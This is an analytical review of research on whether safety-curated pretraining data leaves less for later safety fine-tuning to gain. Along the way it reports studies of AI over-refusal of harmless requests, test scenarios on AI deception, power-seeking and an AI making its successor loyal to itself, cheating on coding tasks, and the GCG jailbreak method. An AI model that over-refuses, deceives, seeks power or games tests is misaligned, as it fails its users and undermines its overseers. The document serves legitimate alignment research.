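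Bai and colleagues point out that an assistant that answers every question with "I don't know" would be harmless and completely useless. It would also have an ASR of zero. Askell and colleagues define a helpful assistant as one that makes a clear attempt at the task unless the task is harmful, and acknowledge that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict when a user wants help with something harmful. A safety gain should therefore be reported with the rate of over-refusal on harmless requests.

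Some safety methods increase over-refusal much more than others. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) tested two methods that steer a model's choice of words as it writes. Without either method, Llama-2 refused 17.8% of the harmless requests in XSTest. It refused 20.1% with SafeInfer and about 80% with SafeDecoding. Anyone who saw only the ASR would miss this increase and could mistake SafeDecoding for a great success.

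Curated pretraining can have the same side effect. Li and colleagues found that SafeLM, the model from *Safety Pretraining*, refused to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style and to design a nappy advertisement. Maini and colleagues, who built SafeLM, report that their method maintained or improved helpfulness on PHTest, a set of harmless requests that seem harmful. Both reports could be right, because two refusals don't establish a rate and PHTest doesn't measure how a model handles ordinary requests.

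The starting model also affects how many harmless requests are refused after fine-tuning. Suppose a flawed reward model gives refusals higher scores on every prompt, harmful or not, and fine-tuning with it multiplies the odds of refusing by ten. A base model that refuses 1% of harmless requests would then refuse 9%, while one that starts at 5.5%, as Olmo-3-7B did on XSTest, would refuse 37%. If curation has already taught a base model to refuse, the same fine-tuning could improve safety by fewer points and reduce helpfulness by more. ASR alone doesn't measure that loss of helpfulness.

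### The limit on the gain

How much could any fine-tuning method gain from a given starting model? Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves an upper limit:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[R]-\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[R]\;\le\;\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)}$$

The left side is the gain in average reward. On the right, $\sigma^2$ describes the spread of reward across the starting model's answers, and the KL divergence measures how far the model has moved from that starting point. If nearly all the starting model's answers earn the same reward, a small move can't raise the average much. A better algorithm can't get around this limit, though a different starting model can change it.

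The proof assumes that the reward is "sub-Gaussian" under the starting model, which roughly means that extreme rewards are no more common than under a bell curve. If they are more common, larger gains are possible. Mroueh notes that most reward models have no built-in maximum, so the assumption may not hold. It does hold when the reward is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for a harmful one. The gain in reward is then the increase in the share of safe answers, and the limit becomes $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$.

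In the worked example, if all prompts are treated alike, the model that starts at 44% moves a distance of 0.34, which limits its gain to 41 points. Its actual gain is 36.7 points, close to that limit. The cleaner model, which starts at 11%, moves only 0.08, and its limit of 20 points is about twice its actual gain of 9.8.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues replace the upper limit with an exact formula for the best achievable gain. It needs no assumption about tails, and it uses only the starting model's answers and their rewards. For a 0-or-1 reward and a tenfold cut in odds, it reduces to

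$$h_0-h_1=\frac{9\,h_0(1-h_0)}{h_0+10(1-h_0)}$$

The product $h_0(1-h_0)$ is the variance of the reward. It is 0.246 at a starting ASR of 44% and 0.098 at 11%, which accounts for most of the difference in points.

With this formula, a laboratory can estimate the best possible gain for each base model before fine-tuning either, usually from fewer than a thousand sampled answers per prompt. Real training may fall well short of this limit. In a safety test on the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that sampling many answers and keeping the one with the highest reward came close to the limit, while DPO and two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, fell substantially below it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves, under mild assumptions, that GRPO settles at a higher success rate than the reference model's, but this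 guarantees only some improvement.

Low reward variance may also slow training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that as this variance falls, the time needed for a fixed improvement in reward grows at least as fast as the variance to the power $-1/3$, other things being equal. Their proof assumes exact gradients and very small training steps, but their experiments with ordinary training gave consistent results. In one experiment, a perfectly accurate reward model that barely separated good answers from bad ones improved a 2.8-billion-parameter model more slowly than less accurate reward models whose rewards varied more. They also show that the same reward model can produce high variance for one language model and very low variance for another.

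The constant-odds result describes the end of successful training, but developers usually stop earlier. After the same number of steps, a cleaner model may have covered less of the distance to its optimum, so returns could diminish even when measured in odds. The effect needn't be large. The variances in the example differ by a factor of 2.5, which raises Razin and colleagues' minimum time by about a third.

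*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports a similar pattern with model size. The experiments used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained language models against smaller, imperfect copies of it. A 6-billion-parameter model scored better overall than a 1.2-billion-parameter one but gained less from optimisation. Both had the same kind of pretraining, so the result is evidence about better starting models in general, not about curated data.

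Gao and colleagues trained models against imperfect copies of a "gold" reward model. The models' gold scores rose at first, then fell as the models learned to exploit the copies' errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO-like methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. A small gain may therefore mean that training went on too long. Gao and colleagues also warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods, because reinforcement learning moves a model much further from its starting point than best-of-n sampling does for the same improvement.

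### Plotting the gain against the starting score

Plotting gain against starting ASR for many models is a poor test for diminishing returns. An upward slope may look like evidence that cleaner models gain less, but the gain is $h_0-h_1$, so $h_0$ is on both axes. The plot would slope upward even if all the final scores were replaced with random numbers.

Noise makes this worse through regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be less extreme when repeated. Gao and colleagues give a formula for a true value $X$ measured with independent noise $Z$, which they apply to reward models. If both are normally distributed and the noise averages zero, the expected true value behind a measurement $\hat{x}$ is

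$$\mathbb{E}[X]+(\hat{x}-\mathbb{E}[X])\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

The same formula applies to safety scores. Suppose a group of base models has true ASRs that average 20%, with a standard deviation of 4 points. A test of 100 prompts adds noise with a standard deviation of about 4 points. A model that scores 28% then has an expected true ASR of 24%. If the laboratory tests it again on fresh prompts without any training, it will score about 24% on average and appear 4 points safer. A model that first scored 12% will appear 4 points less safe on average.

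Plotting final scores against starting scores is safer than plotting gains against them. If the laboratory wants to plot gains, it can test each starting model on two separate sets of prompts, use one result for the horizontal axis and calculate the gain from the other. Using 1,000 prompts instead of 100 would also help, by reducing the noise from 4 points to 1.3.

Starting scores from different papers shouldn't be plotted together. Maini and colleagues released their prompts for base models as a test called JB-Completions, on which their standard base model had an ASR of 44% and their safety-pretrained model had 11%. On the same test, Li and colleagues' baseline had an ASR of 9.89%, even though its pretraining text contained no safety verdicts. Differences in ordinary training data, model ability or grading can evidently matter as much as a deliberate safety measure.

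### A fair comparison

A fair test gives identical fine-tuning to base models that differ only in their pretraining data, and reports each model's scores before and after fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues come close to this design. They pretrained four models of 6.9 billion parameters and varied only the text about AI systems. Where their filter removed documents, they drew replacements from the remaining text to keep the total amount the same. They then gave all four models the same supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, about 150,000 of them about safety, and the same DPO on 270,000 pairs of answers.

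The test conditions must also match. Tice and colleagues averaged every score over eight versions of each prompt, because wording and the order of the choices can affect the result. They also found that telling fine-tuned models to be helpful, honest and harmless lowered misalignment further. If a laboratory gave that instruction only in the final test, it would credit fine-tuning with the instruction's effect.

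"Identical fine-tuning" normally means the same data and settings, including the same $\beta$, and it tests whether the same fine-tuning gains less on a cleaner model. Dymetman argues that fixing $\beta$ across different base models makes the results hard to interpret, because the final success rate then depends on both the setting and the strength of the starting model. The alternative is to fix a target ASR and measure how much less fine-tuning the curated model needs to reach it. To reach an ASR of 1%, the model that starts at 44% needs a 78-fold cut in odds, while the one that starts at 11% needs only a 12-fold cut.

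Even with this design, the fine-tuning has to address the behaviour that the test measures. Tice and colleagues' safety examples mostly concerned toxicity and dangerous requests, while their test covered deception, power-seeking and other ways an AI system might escape control. They point out that this mismatch complicates comparisons between the two stages. A small gain could mean that the base model had little left to correct, or that the fine-tuning taught it something else.

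## Does the same fine-tuning achieve less on a cleaner base model?

The same fine-tuning achieved less on cleaner base models in the most direct test so far. Tice and colleagues gave identical fine-tuning to base models that differed only in their training text about AI systems. The fine-tuning improved the most misaligned of their four main models by 24 percentage points, didn't change a filtered one, and made the cleanest one 4 points worse. Limited room for improvement could explain why a model gained nothing, but not why one got worse, so something else must also have contributed.

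### Four base models

Each of the 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens of web text. It then went through midtraining, a final stage of base training on 50 billion tokens of longer and mostly better text. This stage included some multiple-choice questions to familiarize the models with the format of the later test.

The Unfiltered model learned from this text without any filtering. For the Filtered model, the researchers used a blocklist to remove documents about AI. A single mention of "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "large language models" was enough to exclude a document, as was a word such as "robot" in the same document as "kills" or "manipulates". The blocklist removed 9.3% of the pretraining text and 7.9% of the midtraining text. The researchers accepted many false positives to miss as few documents about AI as possible. One excluded document was a podcast transcript that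 mostly advertised a networking course, then touched on war with another intelligent species.

The other two models trained on all the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of their tokens. Language models wrote these documents as news stories, research papers, film plots and so on, each about an AI in a high-stakes situation. In the documents for one model, Alignment-added, the AI behaves well and the text explains why the AI rejected the alternative. The documents for the other, Misalignment-added, show it behaving badly. Tice and colleagues call the study of such curation "alignment pretraining".

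The test consists of 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them from essays, podcasts and a textbook on AI safety. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The misalignment rate is the share of scenarios in which a model picks the misaligned action, so guessing would give 50%. To check the scenarios, the researchers gave them to GPT-5.2, which picked the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would.

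The synthetic documents closely match part of this test. The researchers generated roughly 2,800 documents of each kind for each of the 2,671 scenarios that came from articles and podcasts, but none for the 1,503 textbook scenarios. Unless otherwise noted, the rates below are for the article and podcast scenarios.

The supervised fine-tuning and DPO that followed used a public recipe from the developers of Olmo 3. Less than a tenth of the examples in each stage concerned safety.

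### Before and after

| Base model | Misalignment rate before | After | Gain in points | Odds after ÷ odds before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment-added | 50.8% | 26.9% | 23.9 | 0.36 |
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 34.9% | 9.8 | 0.66 |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 30.8% | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Alignment-added | 9.2% | 13.2% | −4.0 | 1.5 |

The gain from fine-tuning shrinks at every step from the most misaligned base model to the least. After fine-tuning, the alignment-added model still had the lowest misalignment rate, less than half that of any other model.

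Misalignment-added started worst but finished ahead of both Unfiltered and Filtered. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier to correct. Other researchers proposed the same idea, "alignability", for toxic text.

The factor by which fine-tuning changed the odds of a bad answer ranges from 0.36 to 1.5 across the four models (last column), whereas the idealised calculation for reinforcement learning predicts the same factor for all of them. Applying Unfiltered's factor of 0.66 to the other models would give bad-answer rates after fine-tuning of 23% for Filtered, 6% for Alignment-added and 41% for Misalignment-added. The first two predictions are 7 or 8 points too low, and the third is 14 points too high.

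Averaging over scenarios can distort the odds, but it can't reconcile the prediction with the rise in Alignment-added's misalignment rate. If fine-tuning had lowered the odds of misalignment on every scenario, the average rate would have fallen too. Fine-tuning must therefore have made the misaligned action more likely on some scenarios.

Filtered's score could have fallen by 31 points, but fine-tuning did not lower it. The released 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, whose developers applied much the same recipe plus reinforcement learning to a different base model, scores 15.2% on the same scenarios. A model of this size can evidently do much better than Filtered did.

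The textbook scenarios give an even clearer reason to doubt that the starting score determines the gain. The Unfiltered and Misalignment-added models started at similar scores, 39.6% and 40.1%, but fine-tuning lowered the first by 10 points and the second by 21.

### Text added near the end

Tice and colleagues also trained versions that received the synthetic documents late. Some got them only in midtraining, roughly the last 9% of base training, and others in an extra stage of 1 billion tokens after midtraining, half of it synthetic. The researchers also added alignment documents to the filtered text, both throughout training and late.

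| Base text | Documents added | When | Before | After | Gain in points | Odds after ÷ odds before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Misalignment | Extra final stage | 73.5% | 45.7% | 27.8 | 0.30 |
| Unfiltered | Misalignment | Midtraining | 67.2% | 44.6% | 22.6 | 0.39 |
| Unfiltered | Alignment | Midtraining | 6.0% | 24.2% | −18.2 | 5.0 |
| Unfiltered | Alignment | Extra final stage | 0.9% | 15.2% | −14.3 | 20 |
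| Filtered | Alignment | Throughout | 4.2% | 15.6% | −11.4 | 4.2 |
| Filtered | Alignment | Midtraining | 2.3% | 20.4% | −18.1 | 11 |
| Filtered | Alignment | Extra final stage | 2.8% | 11.9% | −9.1 | 4.7 |

The cleanest base models worsened the most. One rose from 0.9% before fine-tuning to 15.2% after. All six models that started below 10% (these five and Alignment-added) got worse.

Comparing curation methods only on base models can also lead a laboratory to choose the one that does worse after fine-tuning. Alignment documents in midtraining produced a better base model than the same kind of documents throughout training (6.0% against 9.2%, where lower is better). After fine-tuning, the midtraining model was worse (24.2% against 13.2%).

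### Does fine-tuning have a level of its own?

Fine-tuning lowered the rate for every model that started above 31% and raised it for every model that started below 10%. Perhaps it moves models towards some level in between, whatever they learned earlier. If so, a clean model gains little because it is already near or below that level.

A straight line through all eleven models fits the idea quite well. With rates in per cent, $h_0$ before fine-tuning and $h_1$ after it, the line is roughly

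$$h_1 \approx 15+0.4\,h_0$$

On the fitted line, the starting and final rates are equal at 25%. Models tend to move toward that rate from either side, closing about 60% of the distance. The line accounts for about 85% of the variation in the final rates. Measurement errors of a point or two are much too small to flatten the line this much through regression to the mean, because the starting rates run from 1% to 74%.

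The 25% figure should be treated with caution because it comes from only eleven models, several of which share a pretraining run. Fine-tuning also only partly determines the rates, which still ranged from 12% to 46% after identical fine-tuning.

Forgetting is one possible explanation for the pull. Fine-tuning on 2 million conversations about other things could make the model forget some of what it had learned from the synthetic documents, especially those it was trained on late. Its score should then move back towards what it would have been with the same base text and no synthetic documents, which is 34.9% for the unfiltered text. All four late versions built on unfiltered text moved towards that figure, two from above and two from below, and none went past it. But forgetting doesn't explain why Unfiltered improved, or why Misalignment-added ended at 26.9%.

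Another possible explanation is the ordinary assistant character that general fine-tuning teaches. If that character picks the misaligned action in about a quarter of these scenarios, training a very clean model to adopt it would raise the model's rate of misaligned choices. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require running the fine-tuning once without the safety examples and once without the assistant conversations.

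Some of the measured rise could also come from position bias, the tendency to choose an option because of where it appears. A fine-tuned model that always chooses option A would score 50%, because the researchers averaged over both orders of the options, so even a little position bias would raise a clean model's rate. But the researchers found little position bias in most of their models, and the most in Unfiltered, whose rate fell.

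### The prompt matters more than it should

The two columns of the main table come from slightly different tests. The prompt for the base models began by stating that the model was an artificial intelligence. The prompt for the fine-tuned models in that table contained only the scenario and instructions for answering. One of its four wordings also asked for the option that "most aligns with your preferences", a phrase that the base models' prompt did not include.

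The researchers also tested the fine-tuned models with the system prompt "You are an AI assistant", which is a closer match.

| Base model | Before | After, with the "AI assistant" prompt | Gain in points | Odds after ÷ odds before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment-added | 50.8% | 26.8% | 24.0 | 0.35 |
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 41.0% | 3.7 | 0.86 |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 31.4% | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Alignment-added | 9.2% | 12.4% | −3.2 | 1.4 |

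Most of this is reassuring. The order is the same, the odds still don't change by a constant factor, and a line through all eleven models again crosses at 25%.

But the difference in gains between models trained on ordinary and filtered text, which is the comparison closest to the original claim, is now much smaller. In the earlier table, Unfiltered gained 9.7 points more than Filtered. Here it gains 4.2 points more, with a standard error of about 3 points from differences in wording alone (if the errors are independent). So the experiment doesn't clearly show that fine-tuning achieved less on the filtered model than on the unfiltered one. It provides much stronger evidence that this fine-tuning did nothing for models that had learned from alignment documents.

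### How much of the head start survives

Before fine-tuning, Filtered was 13.8 points better than Unfiltered. Afterwards it was 4.1 points better with instructions only and 9.6 points better with the "AI assistant" prompt. Filtering and fine-tuning look like near substitutes with instructions only, where fine-tuning closed most of the gap, but not with the "AI assistant" prompt, where most of the gap remained.

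More of the advantage from adding alignment documents remained after fine-tuning. Alignment-added led Unfiltered by 35.5 points before fine-tuning and by 21.7 after, or 28.6 with the matched prompt. Tice and colleagues call the effect dampened but persistent, which seems right.

Filtering added little when the training data already included the alignment documents. Among base models with documents throughout training, filtering cut the misalignment rate from 9.2% to 4.2%. After fine-tuning, the filtered model was slightly worse with instructions only (15.6% against 13.2%) and slightly better with the "AI assistant" prompt (10.6% against 12.4%). With late documents, the differences were also small, at most 4 points. Tice and colleagues conclude that filtering on this scale isn't worth the complexity or the risk of losing useful text. They would still filter some material, such as detailed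 discussion of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

Adding alignment documents lowered scores on ability tests. After fine-tuning, the average across seven tests was 49% for Unfiltered, 48% for Filtered and between 45% and 47% for the versions with alignment documents added to unfiltered text. Most of the loss for Alignment-added was on two tests of simple reasoning. Its score fell from 85% to 74% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and from 66% to 55% on PIQA, which asks which of two ways of doing an everyday task would work, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers call the loss minor and say the makers of their web dataset had tuned it on several of these tests, so almost any addition might lower the scores. The average loss is small, but a drop of 11 points on a two-choice test is not obviously minor.

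### Objections, and what the researchers say to them

The safety examples concerned misuse, while the scenarios tested deception and power-seeking. Tice and colleagues attribute the rise in Alignment-added's rate to this mismatch. They argue that the mismatch doesn't affect their main finding, that text about AI shapes how a model behaves. That is fair, but because the fine-tuning mostly didn't target the tested behaviour, the experiment can't show how much safety fine-tuning aimed at that behaviour would gain on a clean base model.

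Each condition also had only one training run, which cost about $35,000. The error margins reflect differences in prompt wording but not variation between training runs. The researchers cite other work that found training to be surprisingly stable from run to run.

The first version of Tice and colleagues' paper, posted in December 2025, had less reassuring results. For that version, they added a smaller set of synthetic documents, and only in midtraining. With no system prompt, fine-tuning took their unfiltered model from 41% to 46%, their misalignment model from 61% to 60% and their alignment model, which used filtered text, from 4% to 35%. The nearest equivalents in the later version went from 44.7% to 34.9%, from 67.2% to 44.6% and from 2.3% to 20.4%. The alignment model got worse both times, but the size of the effect changed between versions, as did its direction for the unfiltered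 model. According to *Announcing Geodesic Research*, the group behind the experiment is now moving away from full pretraining runs, so other groups may have to repeat it.

The low starting rates may partly reflect how closely the documents resemble the test. The researchers used the textbook scenarios to address this, and Alignment-added did just as well on them, with its rate falling to 5.9% before fine-tuning. But the same model wrote both sets of scenarios, and they cover the same kinds of risk. When the researchers tried stories about kind and loyal AI characters instead, these had much less effect. They think fiction may contain too much plot and scenery, or that a model this small can't apply a lesson from an everyday story to a crisis.

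Finally, the recipe stopped at DPO. Large developers now do a lot of reinforcement learning after that, which the researchers left to future work.

### Reinforcement learning and larger models

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, fills part of that gap. It used Tice and colleagues' documents on a much stronger model, similar to o4-mini. The team trained one copy on 340 million tokens of alignment documents, another on the same amount of misalignment documents, and a third on neither. All three then received supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

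The three models ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' scenarios, but the gaps were smaller and all three scored much better. On more realistic chat tests, the alignment and misalignment copies mostly did equally well, and both matched or beat the copy with no extra documents. On tests in which the model acts as an agent, such as coding tasks it could pass only by cheating, the three were indistinguishable on average. More reinforcement learning improved scores on all but one of the chat tests, and had a larger effect than the documents did.

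This result is substantial evidence against the idea that a head start from such documents will carry over to everyday use. It is weaker evidence about diminishing returns, because the later training contained no safety examples. The experiment therefore shows how long the head start lasts, not how much safety fine-tuning adds to it. OpenAI also added its documents only in midtraining and notes that the effects of text added earlier might last better.

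Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested models of up to 110 billion parameters on an invented task in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a fictional charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. The researchers first midtrained some models on documents about the charter, then fine-tuned all of them on 8,192 examples in which both approaches give the same answer. In the largest model, the charter documents determined which approach it used, and it followed the charter 90% of the time when the two conflicted. When the researchers replaced only 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew, this fell to 13%.

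The kind of fine-tuning also mattered. In a 26-billion-parameter model, charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points when followed by supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 points when followed by reinforcement learning without written-out reasoning. These tests are fairly simple and mostly had one run each, but they suggest that Tice and colleagues' supervised fine-tuning preserved more of an earlier advantage than other methods might have.

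### When fine-tuning covers the same behaviour

The charter experiment also comes close to testing the original claim with well-aimed fine-tuning. In one version, the fine-tuning examples clearly followed the charter but demonstrated only five of its seven clauses. On those five, models trained with and without charter documents did equally well, scoring at the top of the scale.

The documents helped on the two clauses that fine-tuning never demonstrated. Adherence was 53% with the documents and 19% without them in the largest model, and 37% with and 26% without in a 27-billion-parameter model. So curation and fine-tuning were substitutes on behaviour that fine-tuning covered, but curation kept an advantage, though an unreliable one, on other behaviour.

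Tice and colleagues' safety examples covered little of what the scenarios tested, which may well explain why most of the advantage from the alignment documents remained. If the examples had covered deception and power-seeking, the Unfiltered model might have caught up, but no one has run that experiment.

Baines and colleagues also saw losses somewhat like those of the cleanest models. They invented a dialect of Python and taught models its rules through midtraining documents, then fine-tuned them on demonstrations of half the rules. Models of every size used the other half less as fine-tuning went on. This fits the idea that fine-tuning weakens earlier lessons it doesn't repeat.

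In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short first-person reflections to about 10% of the pretraining documents, in which an assistant comments on the text based on a written set of values. The largest models had 3 billion parameters and were pretrained on 500 billion tokens, and all received the same fine-tuning. On two-choice moral dilemmas that neither pretraining nor fine-tuning had targeted, the model with reflections throughout pretraining chose the risky option about 18 points less often than one pretrained on ordinary text. It also did better than a model pretrained on data with harmful documents filtered out.

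The researchers then compared two fine-tuning datasets with the same prompts. One kept ordinary assistant answers, and the other had answers in the voice and values of the reflections. Switching to the second dataset improved the curated model's choices in the dilemmas clearly more than the ordinary model's, which is the opposite of diminishing returns. The effect was much weaker for resistance to jailbreaks.

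Minder and colleagues also varied the share of safety prompts in the fine-tuning from 0% to 60%. The curated model kept its lead on the dilemmas throughout, and adding safety prompts, which were again about harmful requests, hardly changed any model's dilemma score. In a smaller pair of models, with 1.7 billion parameters and trained on a fifth as much text, the curated model led the one trained on ordinary text by only about 2 points, so small experiments could miss the effect.

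The two teams' results differ on timing. Reflections added only in midtraining did not improve results on the dilemmas, whereas Tice and colleagues got most of their benefit from documents added late. The text may explain the difference, since Tice and colleagues' documents describe situations very similar to those in the test and the reflections don't.

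## Can removing toxic text make a model harder to align?

Removing toxic text did make one small model harder to align. Li, Chen and colleagues, who proposed the idea of "alignability" in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found that general fine-tuning barely reduced the toxicity of a model pretrained on clean web text. When they added text from a notoriously toxic forum to the pretraining data, the model started out more toxic, but the same fine-tuning left it less toxic than the clean model. Tice and colleagues see the success of their misalignment-added model as a similar case. The proposed explanation is much less secure than the result itself.

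### Adding 4chan to clean text

Li and colleagues pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a fully open model with about a billion parameters. Every version trained on the same 20 billion or so tokens of C4, a cleaned-up web crawl, so none suffered from having less clean text. The researchers added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with few rules, in shares from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points. They trained two copies at each share, with different random seeds. The versions with more 4chan text also trained on more text overall, up to 25.7 billion tokens.

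The researchers fine-tuned the models with supervised examples of general instructions and coding help, and with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general preferences between answers. They then had the models continue 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts. Perspective API scored the output from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more toxic text.

| | ToxiGen, clean data | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean data | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
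|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 | 28.00 | 25.78 |
| After DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 |

On ToxiGen, DPO lowered the clean model's score by 2.5 points and the 4chan model's by 22. Headroom can't explain this difference, because the clean model started at 41.40 and had plenty of room to improve. More headroom might help a dirtier model catch up, but it wouldn't make that model finish 11 points ahead. DPO also removed a larger share of the 4chan model's toxicity. It removed 6% of the clean model's, and the same reduction would have left the 4chan model at about 46. Only the account in which filtering hinders fine-tuning predicts that the cleaner model will end up less safe.

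The supervised results are much weaker evidence, since the two models finished only about 2 points apart and each figure comes from two training runs. But they make the DPO result more interesting. If DPO came after supervised fine-tuning here, as it usually does, the two models started DPO with almost the same toxicity and finished 11 points apart on one test and 17 on the other.

### Why a rare concept could be hard to suppress

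At each step, a language model's internal state is a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. Models seem to represent many concepts as directions in that space. The further the point lies along the toxicity direction, the more strongly the state represents toxicity.

A space with $M$ dimensions has room for only $M$ directions at right angles to each other. A language model represents many more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for some concepts must overlap, an arrangement called superposition. This makes it hard to change one concept alone. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with the direction for medical language, then pushing the model away from toxicity also pushes it away from medical language.

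Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of concept $i$, a vector of length 1, and $v_i\cdot v_j$ is the cosine of the angle between $v_i$ and $v_j$. An entanglement of 0 means the concept is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it lies on the same line as another. If $\mathcal{E}_i$ is 0.5, pushing the model 10 units along concept $i$ also moves it 5 units along the concept that overlaps most with $i$.

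For example, three concepts in a plane can lie on lines 60 degrees apart, which gives each an entanglement of 0.5. If two of the lines are instead 30 degrees apart, the third can be 75 degrees from both. Its entanglement falls to 0.26, but the entanglement of the other two rises to 0.87.

The hypothesis is that training gives common concepts clearer directions in the model's representations, while the directions for rare concepts overlap. Filtering makes toxicity rare, which would explain why it is entangled with other concepts and hard to suppress.

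To test the link between rarity and entanglement, the researchers trained a model with only four dimensions on 12 artificial patterns. The patterns came from three Markov chains, which generate sequences by choosing each symbol based on the one before it. The researchers varied how much of the training data came from one chain and repeated the training ten times for each mixture. When that chain was rare, its patterns were more entangled than the rest. With more data from that chain, their entanglement fell sharply towards the others' average of about 0.8.

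That average is high. For $N$ concepts in $M$ dimensions, the most entangled concept must have an entanglement of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}$$

which is 0.43 for 12 concepts in four dimensions. Even the common patterns were therefore a long way from the best possible arrangement. The toy experiment supports the idea that rarity increases overlap, but it didn't involve suppressing a concept.

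Li and colleagues used linear probes to study Olmo-1B, because measuring entanglement would require a list of all the concepts in the model, which nobody can produce. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether a text is toxic. They fitted one to each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information between words. Average accuracy was about 1 point higher in the model trained on data with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained on clean data (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18), and more heads reached a high accuracy. This fits the finding of Longpre and colleagues that models trained on heavily filtered data were worst at recognising toxicity.

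A probe can be accurate even if the direction it finds overlaps heavily with other concepts. The results suggest that Olmo-1B learned more about toxicity from 4chan text, but they don't show that its representation of toxicity became less entangled with other concepts.

### What suppression costs

The most direct test of the mechanism uses steering, which changes a model's internal activity as it writes, without changing its weights. Li and colleagues took the 30 attention heads with the best probes and shifted their activity away from toxicity at three strengths. They also measured the model's loss on ordinary web text, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting the next token.

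| Steering | Clean: ToxiGen | Clean: RealToxicityPrompts | Clean: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: RealToxicityPrompts | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Weak steering cut the 4chan model's ToxiGen score by two-thirds and barely harmed its predictions. Strong steering of the clean model was less effective and harmed its predictions far more.

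But if toxicity is less entangled in the 4chan model, the same steering should damage that model less than the clean one, and at the higher strengths it did more damage. Strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss by 0.61, so the typical probability it gave to the correct next token fell by almost half. The clean model's loss rose by 0.28, and its probability fell by about a quarter. Perhaps the same setting steers a model more strongly when its toxicity signal is stronger. If so, it is fairer to compare the models' toxicity at the same loss. On ToxiGen, the 4chan model is then much less toxic. On *RealToxicityPrompts*, it is less toxic by a few points under weak steering, but the two models are about equal at a loss of around 2.85.

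More 4chan text helped only up to a point. Under steering, toxicity was lowest with 10% 4chan text and rose at higher shares, though it stayed below the clean model's. ToxiGen scores after DPO followed a similar pattern, falling from 38.86 with no 4chan text to 26.88 at 15%, then rising to 29.34 at 20%. Li and colleagues call 10% a sweet spot for their small models and say developers would have to find the best share for their own models.

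This rebound is hard to explain with a simple version of the theory. The base models kept getting better at detecting toxicity as the 4chan share rose, so a clearer concept of toxicity can't be all that matters. Presumably the growing tendency to write toxic text eventually outweighs the benefit of recognising it.

In one test, the researchers attacked four models with GCG, a method that adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request to make the model comply. Without steering, the attack succeeded 80% of the time on the clean model and 82% on the model whose training data was 10% 4chan text. Strong steering lowered these rates to 46% and 38.5%. The test used only 200 requests, so the difference between those two lower rates could be due to chance.

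### Is toxicity the active ingredient?

Besides toxicity, the 4chan text added length and a different style to the training data. At a share of 10%, it gave the model about 2 billion extra tokens, written quite unlike most web pages. When Li and colleagues compared models after the same number of tokens, general knowledge hardly changed, with scores between 31% and 33% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test. They don't report the same comparison for toxicity after fine-tuning. A useful control would add the same amount of harmless forum chat.

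Style could matter in another way. If most of the abuse in the training data appears with forum slang, a model might learn to associate the two. Fine-tuning it to write like a polite assistant could then suppress both. The clean model's toxicity would be scattered through ordinary prose, where a change of style wouldn't remove it. This mechanism is speculative, but it would produce the DPO result without any change in entanglement.

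Another limitation is that the experiment fine-tuned on UltraFeedback, which covers general preferences. A lab trying to reduce toxicity would use pairs in which the rejected answer is toxic, and these might improve the clean model by much more than 2.5 points and close the gap. The experiment therefore shows that a clean model can gain less from general fine-tuning, but not that it gains less from safety fine-tuning.

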